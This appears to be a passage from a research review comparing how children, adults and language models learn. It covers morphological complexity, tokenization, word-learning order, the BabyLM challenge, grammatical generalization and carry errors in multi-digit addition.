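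### First and second languages

Children reliably learn the language around them. According to a research review in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026), they learn particular constructions earlier in some languages than in others, but these differences do not establish a universal ranking of languages by difficulty. Complex word endings may even help children learn. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) cites studies in which children mastered complex systems of endings earlier than simple ones, especially when the endings were regular and had clear meanings.

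Adults learning a second language, by contrast, can continue to struggle with word endings, particularly if their first language works differently. They tend to do better when the two languages are closer, so Estonian speakers have a head start over English speakers in learning Finnish. Which languages are hard for adults therefore depends on their first language.

Models trained on many languages at once resemble these adults, since training in one language can help them learn a related one. A model trained from scratch on a single language is more like a child, and most of the studies below used such models.

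### Blaming the endings

Cotterell and colleagues trained models on European Parliament speeches available in 21 languages, so each model had to predict roughly the same content. They divided each language's total surprise by the number of characters in the English version, because average surprise per character depends on a language's spelling. For example, the last sound of the Czech word "puč" is written with one letter, while the same sound in the German word "Putsch" is written with four. If both words are equally predictable, the German word has less surprise per letter, which makes German look easier.

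English scored 0.85 bits on this measure and Finnish 1.05, where lower is better. The team measured the richness of a language's endings by counting the grammatical categories its word forms distinguish, 6 in English and 198 in Finnish. The rank correlation between richness and difficulty was 0.59. The correlation disappeared when the team replaced every word with its dictionary form, and Finnish became slightly easier than English, at 0.79 against 0.83.

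Removing the endings also removes information, so this result does not by itself show that endings are hard to learn. An ending that shows who did what to whom must add some bits to a model's loss, however well the model has learned the language. Cotterell and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the models were bad at predicting endings, which would be a learning difficulty, or the endings simply carried more information.

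### Sixty-nine languages

Much the same team tried to confirm the result on a larger sample and failed. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added Bible translations to the parliamentary speeches, for a total of 69 languages. They estimated each language's difficulty from a formula for the surprise of a sentence, leaving out random variation:

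surprise of sentence i in language j ≈ nᵢ × exp(dⱼ)

Here nᵢ is the amount of content in the sentence, which all its translations share, and dⱼ is the difficulty of the language. If one language's d is 0.1 higher than another's, its sentences take about 10.5% more bits, because exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105.

In the parliamentary data, the correlation between difficulty and richness of endings fell to about 0.1, which chance could easily explain. Finnish had become much easier, perhaps because the new models were better tuned, and Mielke and colleagues suspect that a few outliers like it had produced the original result. Lithuanian, with 152 grammatical categories, was now among the easiest languages, and German, with 38, was among the hardest. Nearly every language except German also changed rank when the team switched from models that read single letters to models that read pieces of words.

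For the models that read pieces of words, the best predictor of difficulty in the Bibles was the number of different words in the training text, possibly because a Bible is too short to give a model enough examples of each piece when the vocabulary is large. But endings are a major source of different words. In the parliamentary data, vocabulary size and richness of endings had a correlation of 0.69, and Mielke and colleagues concede that the 2018 claim "may very well hold true after all". The two explanations are compatible, because endings multiply the forms of a word, so each form is rarer and the model is trained on fewer examples of it. If this fully explains the difficulty, the difficulty should shrink as the training text grows.

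### Correcting for bytes

Arnett and Bergen first found that models for fusional languages still did better than models for agglutinative ones when all were trained on matched numbers of tokens. Their comparison included 1,989 models covering 252 languages. They then tested three explanations for the gap.

Tokenizers that cut words in the wrong places, such as splitting "books" into "boo" and "ks", don't explain the gap, because tokenizers hit the morpheme boundary more often in agglutinative languages, 66% of the time against 53%. Tokenizers also use their vocabulary less efficiently in agglutinative languages, but this accounted for only a small part of the gap. The remaining explanation was the amount of training data, which is harder to equalize than it seems.

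UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and two or more for a character in any other script. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) defines a language's byte premium as the number of bytes a text takes in that language divided by the number the same text takes in English. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

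| Language | Type | Byte premium | English equivalent of 1,000 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Agglutinative | 1.04 | 957 MB |
| Finnish | Agglutinative | 1.06 | 944 MB |
| Bulgarian | Fusional | 1.81 | 552 MB |
| Greek | Fusional | 1.97 | 508 MB |
| Georgian | Agglutinative | 4.34 | 231 MB |

*Goldfish* (2024) introduced models for 350 languages, with training texts scaled in this way. Arnett and Bergen compared 154 of the languages and found an average perplexity of 143.62 for the agglutinative ones and 132.63 for the fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that no language is harder for a model because of how its words are formed.

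The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The remaining gap is about 0.11 bits per token, and if the two groups were equal, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 13 tries. The byte premiums are also poorly suited to this correction. They mostly reflect the script, so the correction is large for Greek and Bulgarian, which are fusional, but changes little for Turkish and Finnish, the usual examples of languages with rich endings. Differences in byte count therefore can't be the main reason Finnish is harder than English for a model.

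Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, add that Arnett and Bergen did not isolate the effect of the byte correction, because the corrected models also differed from the earlier ones in training text, vocabulary size and choice of languages. A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same language with the same tokenizer and design, one with the correction and one without, and repeat this for many languages.

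### No neutral unit

Poelman and colleagues also argue that none of the usual ways of counting text guarantees equal information. Character, word and token counts depend on how a language builds its words and how a tokenizer splits them. Raw byte counts depend on the script, as the Georgian example shows. Poelman and colleagues consider sentence counts less distorted and the byte correction an interesting alternative. Researchers still use the correction because large collections of translated text are scarce. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) uses it to balance training data for 18 languages.

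The test texts raise the same problem. In Poelman and colleagues' example, the Spanish question "Sabe jugar al ajedrez" could become "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess" in English. Suppose the Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on its sentence, and the English model has 22 on the first translation and 18 on the second. The translator's choice then determines which language looks harder. Translators' choices did matter in the Bible data, where estimated difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.05 among 11 German Bibles, compared with 0.076 among all 106 Bibles.

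Instead of using labels such as "agglutinative", Poelman and colleagues count how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word. The average is 2.1 for English and 7.1 for Finnish. More options should make the next token harder to predict, but Poelman and colleagues have not yet checked the measure against models' scores. Lithuanian may be a counterexample, because it averages 6.3, as high as Estonian, but was among the easiest languages for Mielke and colleagues' models. However, those models used a different tokenizer.

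### Vocabulary and word order

Rich endings also let speakers reorder words. In Czech, "Robot maluje kočku" means "The robot paints the cat". The ending of "kočku" marks the cat as the object, so all six orders of the three words are grammatical. A model of Czech might therefore handle scrambled sentences better than a model of English.

In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ten European languages, using 650,000 sentences per language and word orders ranging from normal through completely irregular to reversed. Irregular order made every language harder to learn, but the five languages with free word order were not significantly more robust to it as a group than the five with fixed order (p = 0.55).

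Statistics about vocabulary, such as average word length and the share of a text that its 100 most common words make up, predicted the scores much better. A formula fitted to nine of the languages predicted the scores of the tenth, and over all ten it explained 97% of the variation. But ten languages is a small sample, and all the texts came from the same parliamentary corpus. Mayer Martins and colleagues point out that these statistics may capture grammar in finer detail than labels like "free word order". A language with many word endings has longer words and more rare ones, so endings may still partly explain the scores.

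The study also supports the suspicion that broken words caused some of the difficulty in the experiments with impossible languages. Shuffling pieces of words raised surprise more than shuffling whole words, most of all in languages such as Finnish, Latvian and Czech, whose words split into more pieces.

Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages often shrink once researchers equalize tokenization, encoding and the amount of data. Models may still need more text to learn a language with many word endings, but nobody has shown that the grammar itself causes this. If children have no such trouble with these languages, the difference between children and models is better evidence of how models receive text than of what they can learn from it.

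### The same invented languages for people and networks

A language can have many endings that are still largely regular, as Turkish does. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) studied regularity directly by teaching networks ten small languages that adults had learned in an earlier experiment.

Groups of volunteers had invented the languages while playing a communication game. Each language had 23 labels for scenes in which one of four shapes moved in some direction. In the most regular languages, one part of the label named the shape and another the direction, while in the least regular ones, similar scenes had unrelated labels. Each language's regularity score was the correlation, across all pairs of scenes, between how much the scenes differed in meaning and how much their labels differed in spelling. The scores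 ranged from 0.09 to 0.85.

A hundred adults, ten per language, had learned the labels by seeing them, picking the right scene for a label, and typing the label for a scene. Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 small recurrent networks from random weights on the same three kinds of exercise. They also gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, all 23 examples in its prompt. Every learner then had to recall the old labels and invent labels for 13 new scenes.

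New scenes have no correct label, so the researchers checked whether learners gave similar labels to similar scenes, old and new. They mainly measured the similarity of two labels by counting the single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer label, and subtracting the result from 1. "Wangsus" and "wangsuus" differ by one letter out of eight, so their similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

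People, recurrent networks and GPT-3.5 all generalized more systematically in the more regular languages, and their labels were more alike. For one new scene, most people and GPT-3.5 answered "muif-i", while a recurrent network answered "muif-a".

The networks differed from people mainly in how well they memorized. People got 33% of the labels they had been taught wrong, compared with 14% for the recurrent networks after 100 rounds of training and 7% for GPT-3.5, which could copy the answer from its prompt. With enough training, the recurrent networks learned even the irregular languages well. As training went on, regularity had less effect on their recall and more on how they labeled new scenes. Early in training, they often did best on moderately regular languages, possibly because some of these used one label for two different scenes, which left less to learn.

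The experiment tests which languages are easier to learn, but not how much practice each learner needs. People watched short videos, while the recurrent networks received six numbers per scene. All the human participants were adults who already spoke a language. Galke and colleagues predict that children will show the same preference, and have planned a study to test this.

Evidence from real languages is harder to interpret. Galke and colleagues reanalysed an older test in which models had to inflect unfamiliar words, and found that accuracy fell steeply as languages became more irregular (ρ = −0.96). But *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), which used made-up words, found that training resources mattered more than grammar. Models were much more accurate in Spanish than in Catalan, which has far less text online. According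 to Galke and colleagues, languages with few speakers tend to be less regular and to have less text, so the effects of grammar and training resources are hard to separate.

People and networks may not need similar minds to agree. In a regular language, the same parts recur in many labels, so 23 examples give more practice with each part, which helps any learner that can reuse parts. The irregular languages reveal more about inductive bias because the examples don't determine how to label new scenes. In those languages, the networks' labels for these scenes had little in common with people's, but people also agreed less with one another.

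## Children's first words and grammar

Unlike the adults in Galke and colleagues' experiment, children learning their first words have no earlier language to draw on. Parents in several countries have recorded which words their children say at each age, so researchers can compare children's progress with the learning curves of networks trained on about as many words as a small child hears.

### Accelerating word learning

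Frank analysed vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, from three American datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Each child's parents had filled in the checklist at least three times, marking the words the child could say.

The analysis treats every word as a bucket and each time the child hears the word as a drop. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. In the simplest version all drops are the same size, but Frank let their size change with age. The probability that child i says word j is

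P = exp(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here δⱼ is the difficulty of the word and θᵢ is the child's ability, which depends on age t in months:

θᵢ(t) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(t/18) + log H

The term ξᵢ is the child's efficiency at 18 months, H is the number of waking hours in a month (a constant), and the exponent κᵢ measures acceleration. An hour of listening contributes equally to learning at any age if κᵢ is 1, and contributes more at later ages if κᵢ is greater than 1.

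The first formula implies that the odds of saying the word, P/(1 − P), equal exp(θᵢ − δⱼ). The odds are therefore proportional to t^κ, so doubling a child's age multiplies them by 2^κ. Average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. At the lowest value, the odds increase by a factor of 2^10.6 ≈ 1,550, so a child with a 1% chance of saying a word at 12 months would have a 94% chance at 24 months. With a κ of 1, the chance at 24 months would be about 2%.

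A κ of 1 fits the checklists very badly. When Frank fixed κ at 1, the estimated ages at which children learn the words ranged from 5 months to 21 years. With acceleration, they ranged from 14 to 35 months. Parents don't seem to cause the acceleration by talking more to older children, since the number of words adults spoke per hour hardly changed with the child's age in four sets of home recordings.

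Frank calculated κ for GPT-2 from each word's learning curve. At a κ of 1, doubling the training text doubles the ratio of what the network has learned about a word to what it has yet to learn. In networks trained on 24 million words of conversation with children, the values clustered around 1. Because these networks went through the same text many times, Frank also trained 180 networks on different amounts of it, starting at 500,000 words, and again found no acceleration. Fitting the networks' type of curve to the children's data still gave typical values of about 8 and 10 in two of the American datasets, so the difference between children and networks doesn't come from the two ways of estimating κ.

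The networks' average surprise on the checklist words, L, followed a power law, L = E + B/D^β, where D is the number of words in the training text and E is the surprise that no amount of text removes. β was about 0.32, so each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the remaining reducible surprise (1 − 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.20). This share was the same for small and large corpora, but the equivalent share for children rose with age. Frank gives the example of a toddler, who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler, who may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

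Frank suggests that children accelerate mainly because their memory and processing speed improve and because they learn to use the words and grammar they know to work out new words. Only the second cause comes from experience with language, and κ can't separate the two because it measures growth with age. GPT-2 does not mature during training, so the gap between 1 and 10.6 may partly reflect brain development. Comparing children of the same age who have heard very different amounts of speech would help to separate the two causes.

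The measure relies on parents' reports of what children say, so a child who merely gets better at pronouncing words will seem to have learned more of them. Frank also points out that the evidence comes from how well a formula fits the data, not from an experiment that tests the cause, and that most children's records are too sparse to measure their individual acceleration. The only network tested was a small GPT-2. A large model can learn a new word from a few examples in its prompt, much like the preschooler with "ibex", but usually only after training on far more text than any child hears.

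### Which words come first

In *Word acquisition in neural language models* (2022), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen tested whether language models find the same words easy as children do, even if the models learn more slowly. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability, had fallen a set part of the way from chance level to its final value. A word's frequency in the training text best predicted when a model learned it, but frequency alone predicts little about when children learn a word.

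Their measure only used contexts in which the word belongs, so a network that predicted "ball" everywhere would score well without knowing much about the word. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore added contexts where the word doesn't belong and comparisons with a much larger model, making nine measures in all. They trained GPT-2 on three corpora, ranging from 29 million tokens of child-directed speech to 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and subtitles. For 305 words, they compared the order in which the models learned them with the age at which half of American children say each one. No correlation was above 0.31, and many were close to zero or negative.

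The table shows how much of the variation in learning times each property of a word explains by itself. The GPT-2 figures are for the largest corpus and Chang and Bergen's measure.

| Property | Children | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.4% | 61.4% |
| Concreteness | 26% | 29.8% |
| Word class | 20% | 30.4% |
| Number of letters | about 0% | 13.5% |
| All four, plus the length of the sentences the word occurs in | 41.7% | 61.6% |

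Children learn words early if they name things that can be seen and touched, whereas GPT-2 learned abstract words first. GPT-2 probably did so because the most common words in any text, such as "the" and "of", are abstract. Adding word frequency to the other properties improves predictions of children's learning, raising the share of variation explained from 36.3% to 41.7%.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, October 2026) tested whether the order in which its networks learned words helps predict the age at which children learn them, beyond what each word's frequency, concreteness and word class already predict. Feng and Frank compared the predictions with and without the networks' learning order using AIC, a score that falls when predictions fit the data better and rises with each extra predictor. They had decided in advance to count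 a drop of more than 2 as an improvement, but adding the learning order raised the score by 0.66.

They also trained networks on recordings from individual children's homes and compared them with 65 vocabulary reports for 20 of the children. A network trained on a child's own surroundings predicted slightly better which words that child could say. Counting how often each word occurred worked a little better still, and after correcting for frequency the network's advantage reversed. These networks were trained on very little text, about 4.7 million words across all the home recordings, but Ficarra and colleagues' much larger corpora didn't produce a childlike order of learning either.

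In another positive result, described by Ficarra and colleagues, Eva Portelance and others found in 2023 that a word's surprisal (how unpredictable it is for a model) improves predictions of when children learn it. They measured surprisal at the end of training, so the result concerns how predictable a word is for a trained model, not when the model learned it.

The mismatch in order could come from the input rather than from an inductive bias. A child who sees someone hold up a ball gets information about the word "ball" that a transcript doesn't contain. Consistent with this, Ficarra and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on both images and text learned words in a more human-like way. They add that toddlers can at first say only one or two words at a time, which may make concrete words more common in records of their speech.

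### The BabyLM challenge

Children's knowledge of grammar is harder to record with a checklist, so most research on it tests networks against adult judgements. The largest effort is BabyLM, an annual competition to train the best language model on a limited number of words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organizers rounded the upper figure up to 100 million for the main track. A smaller track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

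BabyLM training only loosely matches a child's experience of language. More than half of the original corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, but most of that came from film and video subtitles, and only 5% of the corpus was speech to children. Participants may also build their own corpus within the word limit (BabyLM, 2026). Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that one winner in the third edition used no speech to children. They also object to repeated training on the same text, because ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, while a child hears each conversation once. The organizers reply that people revisit in memory what they have heard, but have limited training to ten passes since the third edition.

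The main grammar test is BLiMP, the set of sentence pairs that Janarthan and colleagues also used. Bazin and colleagues report best scores of 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million, both from GPT-BERT, the winner of the second edition. Individual adults score close to 90%. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, so even the best of these networks is behind a five-year-old who has heard half as many words as it was trained on.

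The fourth edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), added a track for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on the challenge's leaderboard on 6 May 2026 were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. A separate model trained only on French scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French. Each language has its own test, so the scores don't show that French is easier to learn. The English score is lower than GPT-BERT's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2026 edition uses a filtered version of BLiMP.

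The networks with the best scores learn at least partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a child listening to a sentence can't use the words that come later. GPT-2, which reads from left to right, reached only 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. Networks that read in both directions also won all three tracks of *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a related competition with 18 teams.

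Making networks' training more like a child's experience has helped less than one might expect. Many participants in the first edition presented simple text before complex text, mostly without success. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children. GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words of it scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on that much Wikipedia. They suggest that children have different inductive biases from networks, or respond to something a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking. Another study, however, found that child-oriented text worked better than Wikipedia on a different test.

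### Surface patterns and grammatical structure

BLiMP averages over many kinds of grammar, so a model can score well overall and still fail on particular rules. Chomsky's argument for inborn grammar relies on rules for which children hear little evidence, such as the English rule that forms a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front. A learner who had heard only simple sentences might instead move the first auxiliary, turning "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The English rule is hierarchical because it depends on how words group into clauses, while the learner's rule depends only on word order.

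Bazin and colleagues review several tests of which rule networks tend to learn. In a 2023 study by Aditya Yedetore and others, networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children failed to follow the hierarchical rule. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65% overall on PoSH-Bench, a newer set of sentence pairs built around such constructions. It scored barely above chance on questions, and increasing the training text to 50 million words didn't help.

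Another test, MSGS, measures inductive bias more directly. A network learns to sort sentences using examples that fit both a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". New sentences that fit only one rule then show which it has learned. Most entries in the first BabyLM challenge followed the surface rule. The winner of the 100-million-word track had a weak preference for the grammatical one, so a network trained on that much text can acquire such a preference.

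Other evidence suggests that small networks rely heavily on local word patterns. Feng and Frank compared GPT-2 with a program that predicts each word from counts of sequences up to five words long. Under their standard training settings, GPT-2 began to predict home recordings better than this program only after 800,000 to 1.6 million words of training text. After 25,000 words, it had gained 33.5 percentage points on choosing the right form of a pronoun but only 0.1 on matching subjects with verbs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words. Grammar could still matter, because most of the variation in probability is between common and rare words, and the remaining 2%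 could decide which of two nearly identical sentences gets the higher probability.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, present evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tested two theories of how children learn grammar. One is that children form abstract categories early and use them to learn individual words. The other is that they first memorize the phrases they hear and generalize from them later. Both have some support. Children say things like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard, but they also often use a verb only in the combinations they have heard.

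Jian and Manning studied 450 copies of GPT-2 saved during training to see whether it first learned how classes of verbs behave or how individual verbs do. They compared verbs of giving, such as "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "walk". Both can come before "to the", but the next word tends to be a recipient, such as "family", after a verb of giving and a place, such as "airport", after a verb of motion. For each pair of verbs, they measured how much GPT-2's predictions for the next word differed. The two classes separated 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. If GPT-2 had memorized phrases first, "sell" and "give" should soon have become as different from each other as from "walk". For two other classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", both differences appeared at once. In a program that only counted the words near each verb, individual verbs diverged before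 the classes did.

These findings are compatible with Bazin and colleagues' review because a verb class and a hierarchical rule are different kinds of abstraction. A network can learn that "sell" and "give" belong together from the words that usually follow them, without grouping words into clauses. Relative clauses are harder. In "the person that they sold the land to", no noun needs to follow "to" because "the person" already fills that role. GPT-2 learned this for verbs like "speak" after about 950 steps and for verbs like "sell" after about 1,900. It generalized within each class of verbs but didn't learn one rule for all relative clauses at once.

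The amount of data also differs. Jian and Manning used networks trained on ordinary web text, without trying to match a child's input, and tested only one network design in one language. Repeating the analysis on a network trained on 10 million words would show whether verb classes also come first when examples are scarce.

Neither set of results settles whether children need an inborn grammar. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, because the models don't learn the relevant rules from the amount of language a child receives, but that this failure doesn't prove him right.

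### A peak partway through training

Most studies test only the finished model, which should match people best if networks become more like people as they learn. *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models* (2025) recommends testing copies saved at regular intervals during training and notes that researchers often skip this step.

*Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma, 2024) compared copies of models saved during training with children's development. It covered ten families of models and four sets of tasks, on numbers, language, concepts and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Whatever the size of the model, agreement with human development peaked partway through training and then fell. Shah and colleagues conclude that training after the peak makes a model better at prediction without making it more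 human-like.

No one appears to have repeated this test directly. The closest later result is from *From Language to Cognition*, which found that as models get better at predicting the next word, they also match human behaviour and brain activity more closely, but only until they surpass human proficiency in language. That is consistent with a peak, but the study did not look at how children develop.

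A peak could also arise without any change in how a model learns. A model that ends up far better than a child must have been about as good as one earlier in training, and a measure sensitive to overall scores would show the closest match at that point. Training too long on a small corpus can also lower scores. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a network trained on 10 million tokens for ten passes. Its score on a grammar test with words from children's conversations rose until the third pass and then fell.

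*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) adds that models and children differ in the amount, type and order of their input, which makes it hard to match a stage of training to an age. Comparing difficulty profiles would avoid part of this problem, because a general rise in scores doesn't change the ranking of tasks until the scores approach 100%. If the rankings for models and children also agreed most early in training, in networks trained on as much text as a child receives, that would be much better evidence that later training leads models away from human development.

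## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Children pick up grammar without lessons, but most learn to add long numbers at school. To add 147 and 255, a pupil writes one number under the other and adds from the right. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so the pupil writes 0 and carries 1 again, and the hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. However long the numbers are, each step involves only two digits and a carry.

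Carrying is the hard part of addition for people. A pupil must remember each carry or write it down, so 147 + 255 is harder than 142 + 255, which has none. A longer sum gives more chances to make a mistake but needs no new skill. None of the studies below gave people and models the same long sums, so the comparison is based on how the school method works rather than on measured human error rates.

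A language model that answers directly has to write the 4 of 402 first. That digit is 3 or 4 depending on the units, because the tens add up to 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one from the units.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test of six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer" for 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, failing only when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

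Two kinds of mistake explained most of the wrong answers. One is a carry slip, where the model carries when a column's digits and any incoming carry add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. The other is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time.

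Carry slips and misaligned numbers together accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly made carry slips, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced answers far longer than the correct one, sometimes by thousands of digits.

Misalignment seems to be related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. GPT-4o and, apparently, Claude Opus 4.1 also use three-digit tokens, and when they misaligned numbers, they most often did so by three places. The Google models use one-digit tokens and usually shifted numbers by one place, so the typical shift in both cases was one token. Longer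 tokens may help, though, because the models with one-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often.

### How small slips add up

Carry slips become more common in longer sums because there are more borderline columns, where the total is 9 or 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. If the column receives a carry, the borderline pairs are the nine that add up to 8 and the ten that add up to 9. Either way, 19% of columns are borderline when the digits are random.

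Suppose a model slips with probability p at each borderline column, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n of them without a slip is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A 50-digit sum has about 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 borderline columns. If the model gets 1% of borderline columns wrong (p = 1%), it gets about 0.99^9.5 ≈ 91% of such sums right, ignoring other kinds of error. At the same error rate, it gets about 83% of 100-digit sums right.

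To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of those columns each model got right before its first carry slip. The formula matched Gemma 3 27B well and the other models less closely. Several slipped less often at the last borderline column than it predicted. Falling accuracy on longer sums doesn't by itself show that a model adds differently from a person, because a careless pupil who forgot one carry in a hundred would also do worse on them. The stronger evidence is that the models forgot the carry from a column that adds up to 10 much more often than from one that adds up to 15, which a pupil working from the right has no obvious reason to do.

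### Later models

Newer models do better when they have room to reason. Mohsenvand (2026) published results in *Sketchpad* on 31 October for 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. They got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each model could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, whereas Google's prompt asked for just the answer, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

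Mohsenvand also tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that solved only 23 of the 220 problems by itself. After fine-tuning on single steps of written arithmetic, it solved all of them with the help of an ordinary program that showed it a few digits at a time, recorded its results and moved to the next place. Addition required only 242 different steps. Even a small network can therefore learn the individual steps perfectly. Finding the right digits and keeping track of the carries remain difficult, and pupils use paper to help with both.

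### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes the leading digit first could predict the carry from the next column alone. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested this on three smaller models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which answered without written steps.

In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are, and one digit of lookahead is enough to get the first digit right. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, and a model that ignores the units can only guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4. Mistral and Gemma made most of their errors on the first digit in such cases. Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. While Mistral and Gemma were writing the hundreds digit, the probes could identify the tens digit of the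 answer fairly well but the units digit less than 24% of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model looking ahead one digit would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the models' scores of 94.6% to 98.0%. But they gave each of the 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, the same weight. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so guessing when it does would give an overall accuracy of 95%. Three of the four scores are clearly above that, which suggests that the models used some information from digits further right. The concentration of errors in columns that add up to 9 is better evidence for limited lookahead than the overall score.

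The carry is harder to guess when a sum has more numbers. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 3, so the carry out of it is uncertain when the column's digits total 7 to 9, 17 to 19 or 27 to 29. Accuracy on the first digit fell as Baeumel and colleagues included more numbers in the sum, roughly as the lookahead idea predicts. One-digit tokens are not the cause, because Llama-3 uses three-digit tokens and showed the same pattern on six-digit sums. It handled a carry into the first token of the answer if the carry came from the very next column, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the carry started one column further right and had to pass through a column that added up to 9.

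The models may also estimate the carry as a rough quantity. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses a measure called carry potential, the total of everything to the right of a column, expressed in units of that column. For the hundreds in 147 + 255, it is (47 + 55)/100 = 1.02, and rounding down gives the carry, 1. When Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models added three long numbers, most of their wrong digits were off by one. According to *Close enough?* (2026), such errors are common where the carry potential is close to a whole number and rare elsewhere. Slightly inaccurate estimates would produce this pattern, because estimating 0.98 instead of 1.02 would change the carry from 1 to 0. A person estimating a total in their head could make the same mistake, but the written method avoids it.

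### The order in which networks learn digits

The training data of commercial models contains an unknown number of sums. Researchers can control that number by training small networks from scratch on only arithmetic.

In *Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026), Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues reported that such networks often learn digits in an order teachers would be unlikely to choose. They trained a network with about 10 million weights on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999. It learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. When it had to multiply a long number by a single digit, it learned the digits from both ends towards the middle. When it had to compare two numbers, it learned the digit places in parallel, and its accuracy on the thousands place dropped for a while as it learned when to answer "equal".

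Zhao and colleagues explain the order by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If one of the four numbers starts with a 9, the total is more likely to have a high thousands digit. The units digit of one number alone doesn't help predict the units digit of the total, because the other three numbers make every digit equally likely. It does help once the carry is known. If the units produce no carry, they add up to less than 10, so a 7 in one number means that the answer ends in 7, 8 or 9. During training, the network's error fell sharply each time its predictions began to reflect another of these relationships, starting with the highest digit.

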